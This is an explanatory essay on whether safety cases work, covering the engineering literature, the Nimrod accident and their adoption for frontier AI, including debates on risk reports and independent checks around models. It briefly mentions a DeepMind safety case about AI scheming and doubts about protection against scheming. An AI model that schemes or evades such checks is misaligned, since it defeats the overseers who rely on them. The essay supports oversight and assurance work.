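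Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN, drew on his experience instead of a sample in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?* The Military Aviation Authority summarises the seven traps he described:

- **The apologetic case:** engineers write it after finishing the design, when they can only make excuses for faults.
- **The document-centred view:** they aim to produce a document instead of a convincing argument.
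- **The approximation to the truth:** they leave out awkward details, for example by claiming that all hazards are under control and referring the reader to a log that shows otherwise.
- **The prescriptive case:** they copy a familiar structure without asking whether it suits the system.
- **Shelf-ware:** nobody consults the safety case after its approval.
- **An imbalance of skills:** the authors know how to build an argument, but the reviewers do not know how to challenge it.
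- **The illusion of pictures:** an elaborate diagram gives people unjustified confidence.

Kelly thought organisations should worry when every safety case in a field begins to look the same. This is a risk for AI developers, who are starting with a few published templates.

NASA commissioned broader research on whether the method has benefits. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), the same researchers used published literature and interviews to examine how effective assurance cases are. They identified seven claimed benefits, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, clarify responsibilities and offer an efficient route to certification.

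These are mostly the opinions of people who use the method. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, note that the literature behind the NASA study contained very little systematic testing. They describe accounts of successful projects, such as one about the Channel Tunnel, as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They call the evidence weak even though all three work on safety cases at the University of York and had no obvious reason to play it down. They add that this does not show that safety cases are useless, and that most other safety activities lack good evidence too.

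### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

Comparing the number of catastrophic accidents before and after an industry adopts safety cases is not enough to show whether they work, because such accidents are too rare. Suppose an industry averages one catastrophe every 20 years. If safety cases had no effect, it would still have a 37% chance of no catastrophe in the next 20 years. If they halved the accident rate, the chance would be 61%, only about 1.7 times as high. The industry would need about 60 years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

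The timing also distorts the comparison. Governments often introduce safety cases after a disaster, as Britain did offshore after Piper Alpha, so the "before" period includes an unusually bad event. Accidents would probably become less frequent afterwards even without safety cases. Other things also change at about the same time. Britain's offshore industry got a new regulator, and Lord Cullen's 106 recommendations covered much more than safety cases.

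A controlled experiment would avoid these problems, but few companies would pay to assure the same system twice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also argue that researchers should compare safety cases with other precautions rather than with doing nothing, because engineers could spend the same money and attention on those precautions.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents the usual software standard requires. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to measure how well the engineers understood and controlled the ways their software could contribute to a hazard. They would then count safety incidents linked to the software over five years. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that a clearer, more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional braking software,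 but might reduce incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They have not run the study, which would be expensive.

The first measurement would suit AI because developers could make it without waiting for a catastrophe. A company could record each time that writing a safety case led someone to change the model, add a safeguard or delay a release. An outside researcher could then check whether a team that used only tests and a hazard log had found the same problems. If writing safety cases almost never led to changes, that would be strong evidence of paper safety.

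### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

The most fundamental objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, raised it in 2011. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, so Leveson wants them to try to show that it is unsafe.

The Nimrod safety case fits this criticism closely. Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases can become self-fulfilling prophecies and warns that GSN encourages this, because the diagram starts with the conclusion the engineers hope to reach. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

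Defenders reply that a good safety case already includes a search for danger. Its writers start with hazard analysis, which can include Leveson's own method, and look for defeaters as they write. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised engineers to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe", and to state where more work is needed. An independent team can also write counter-cases, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did. These precautions are sensible, but no study has established how much they reduce the bias.

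Leveson's approach also requires an argument. If a team tries hard to show that a system is unsafe and fails, someone must still decide whether to use it. Treating the failed attempt as proof of safety would be the fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues call "arguing from ignorance", unless the team could show that its search was thorough enough. To do so, the team would have to explain what it looked for, how it looked and why it would probably have found a serious problem, and that explanation would be a large part of a safety case.

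#### The two meanings of "risk case"

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered and rejected the idea.

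The Ministry of Defence saw little need for the change, perhaps because it thought safety cases already centred on risk. Its current guidance describes a safety case as having an assessment of risk "at its core". The proposed definition also had the serious drawback of leaving out the structured argument and body of evidence that a reviewer has to examine. A new name would probably not have helped the Nimrod's engineers, who could have assumed the risks were under control as easily as they assumed the aircraft was safe.

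Clymer and colleagues used the term "risk case" differently in 2024. They proposed that a second team write one to argue that an AI system is too dangerous, and that decision-makers review it alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities have already rejected risk cases. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the ministry rejected risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, so its decision doesn't show whether adding an opposing argument would improve a review.

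### The objections from AI safety researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a version of Leveson's objection about AI safety cases. He expects that writing them would harm researchers' thinking, because the researchers would be looking for reasons to call a model safe. He would prefer them to collect and report evidence about the model's risks, whatever it shows.

Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers are supposed to do that throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt has identified a fault in AI safety cases that developers write only at release, and his criticism echoes an old debate among safety engineers. Clymer reports that working on safety cases improved his thinking by leading him to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many copies of a model are in use. The two experiences are compatible, because a researcher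 who is free to conclude that no safety case is possible may learn a lot by trying to write one, whereas an employee with a release date to meet has a strong reason to produce one.

Greenblatt also doubts that safety cases would change what companies do. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, he thinks developers are unlikely to have good enough security or protection against scheming to make a convincing case, and unlikely to slow down on their own without one. He expects the effect to be smallest on the least responsible companies. He worries about tests that a company would cite if the results were reassuring but ignore if they were alarming.

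Defenders can reply that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence counts against release, but this works only if someone can enforce it. Offshore regulators can enforce it against oil companies, but no frontier AI developer needs a regulator's acceptance before releasing a model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped much of its commitment to hold back models, which also fits Greenblatt's prediction. For now, his objection holds against voluntary safety cases, though it is also a reason to make them compulsory.

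Buhl and colleagues argue for adopting safety cases but acknowledge the danger of false reassurance. They respond that a written argument exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. The review of DeepMind's case supports this, since outsiders found serious gaps by examining the published reasoning. The Nimrod safety case also had visible gaps, with many hazards left open or unclassified, but the people responsible for checking it accepted it anyway.

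The last common objection is that safety cases take too much work. Clymer, who helped introduce them to AI, thinks that publishing comprehensive ones is currently more work than it is worth. Safety engineers try to limit the work by matching it to the problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins discuss a model called the McDermid Square, in which a familiar solution to a familiar problem needs the least argument and evidence, and a new solution to a new problem needs the most. This could spare the developer of a simple office tool a great deal of work, but not frontier developers, whose systems are new and have uses that nobody has assessed before.

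#### Making the model safe or using it safely

Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases but think that many people working on AI are trying to assure the wrong thing. They warned earlier that people can overlook hazards before anyone writes the argument. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that as AI takes over more of a system, developers shift their attention from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe. They consider this shift a mistake because nobody understands a large model well enough to show that training has removed its dangerous behaviour. Such a model can have a huge number of defects, each very rare, so correcting the ones that testers find leaves many others.

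They would therefore add independent checks around the model, like the program that compares the hospital's summaries with its allergy lists, so that no single failure can cause an accident. For example, a working fire suppression system might have saved the Nimrod even though the engineers had misjudged the risk of a leak.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that this approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. A conventional program cannot judge whether an answer to an open-ended research question is correct or harmless, so another AI model may have to check it, and that model could have the same faults as the first. They also advise policymakers to prioritise failures and misuse of today's systems over existential threats, which they considered remote in 2025. That forecast is much less certain than their engineering advice, which would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong.

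### How the alternatives compare

Safety cases have at least three rivals, each with its own way of going wrong:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive standards | Inspectors can check compliance fairly easily | They may not cover a new hazard | Well-understood technology in stable conditions |
| Risk reports | The authors can report danger as readily as safety | Nobody has to show that the risk is acceptable | Where no authority can refuse permission |
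| Testing without an overall argument | Results arrive quickly and concern the actual system | Readers must work out for themselves what the results justify | Early research and low-stakes uses |
| Safety cases | The developer must explain why the evidence is enough | They are costly and prone to bias, and need skilled critics | New, dangerous systems that someone has the power to reject |

Civil aviation is the best argument for prescriptive standards. It has an exemplary safety record, and its software engineers work mainly to detailed guidelines. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* explains that guidelines essentially specify what evidence engineers must produce, whereas an assurance case adds an explicit argument about what that evidence shows. The guidelines work because they draw on decades of experience. The Military Aviation Authority adds that airliners fly in a stable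 and well-understood setting, while military aircraft do many different and dangerous jobs. General-purpose AI is more like military aircraft, and engineers have nothing comparable to civil aviation's experience to draw on. But where engineers already know how to prevent a problem, such as a stolen password, a fixed rule takes less work than an argument and is harder to evade.

Before 2024, many AI developers tested their systems without making a safety argument. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, ranks this as stronger assurance than assertion alone but weaker than a reasoned safety case. The ranking is based on what each approach contains and does not show which leads to fewer accidents. A safety case built on poor tests gives no more assurance than the tests themselves, and its persuasive structure may hide their weakness.

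Risk reports are the strongest alternative to safety cases for frontier AI. Greenblatt prefers them because researchers disagree so much about the dangers, and Clymer now prefers them in the near term because they take less work and are more politically acceptable. A company that can't make a convincing safety case can still publish a risk report, so the public learns about a danger that might otherwise stay private. But risk reports are open to the same bias as safety cases. Anthropic used its reports to argue that the risk was very low, and METR found that one of them relied on a survey whose wording encouraged reassuring answers.

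A government could require every frontier developer to report the risks it finds, including those it cannot yet control, and require a safety case only for decisions that a regulator has the power to block.
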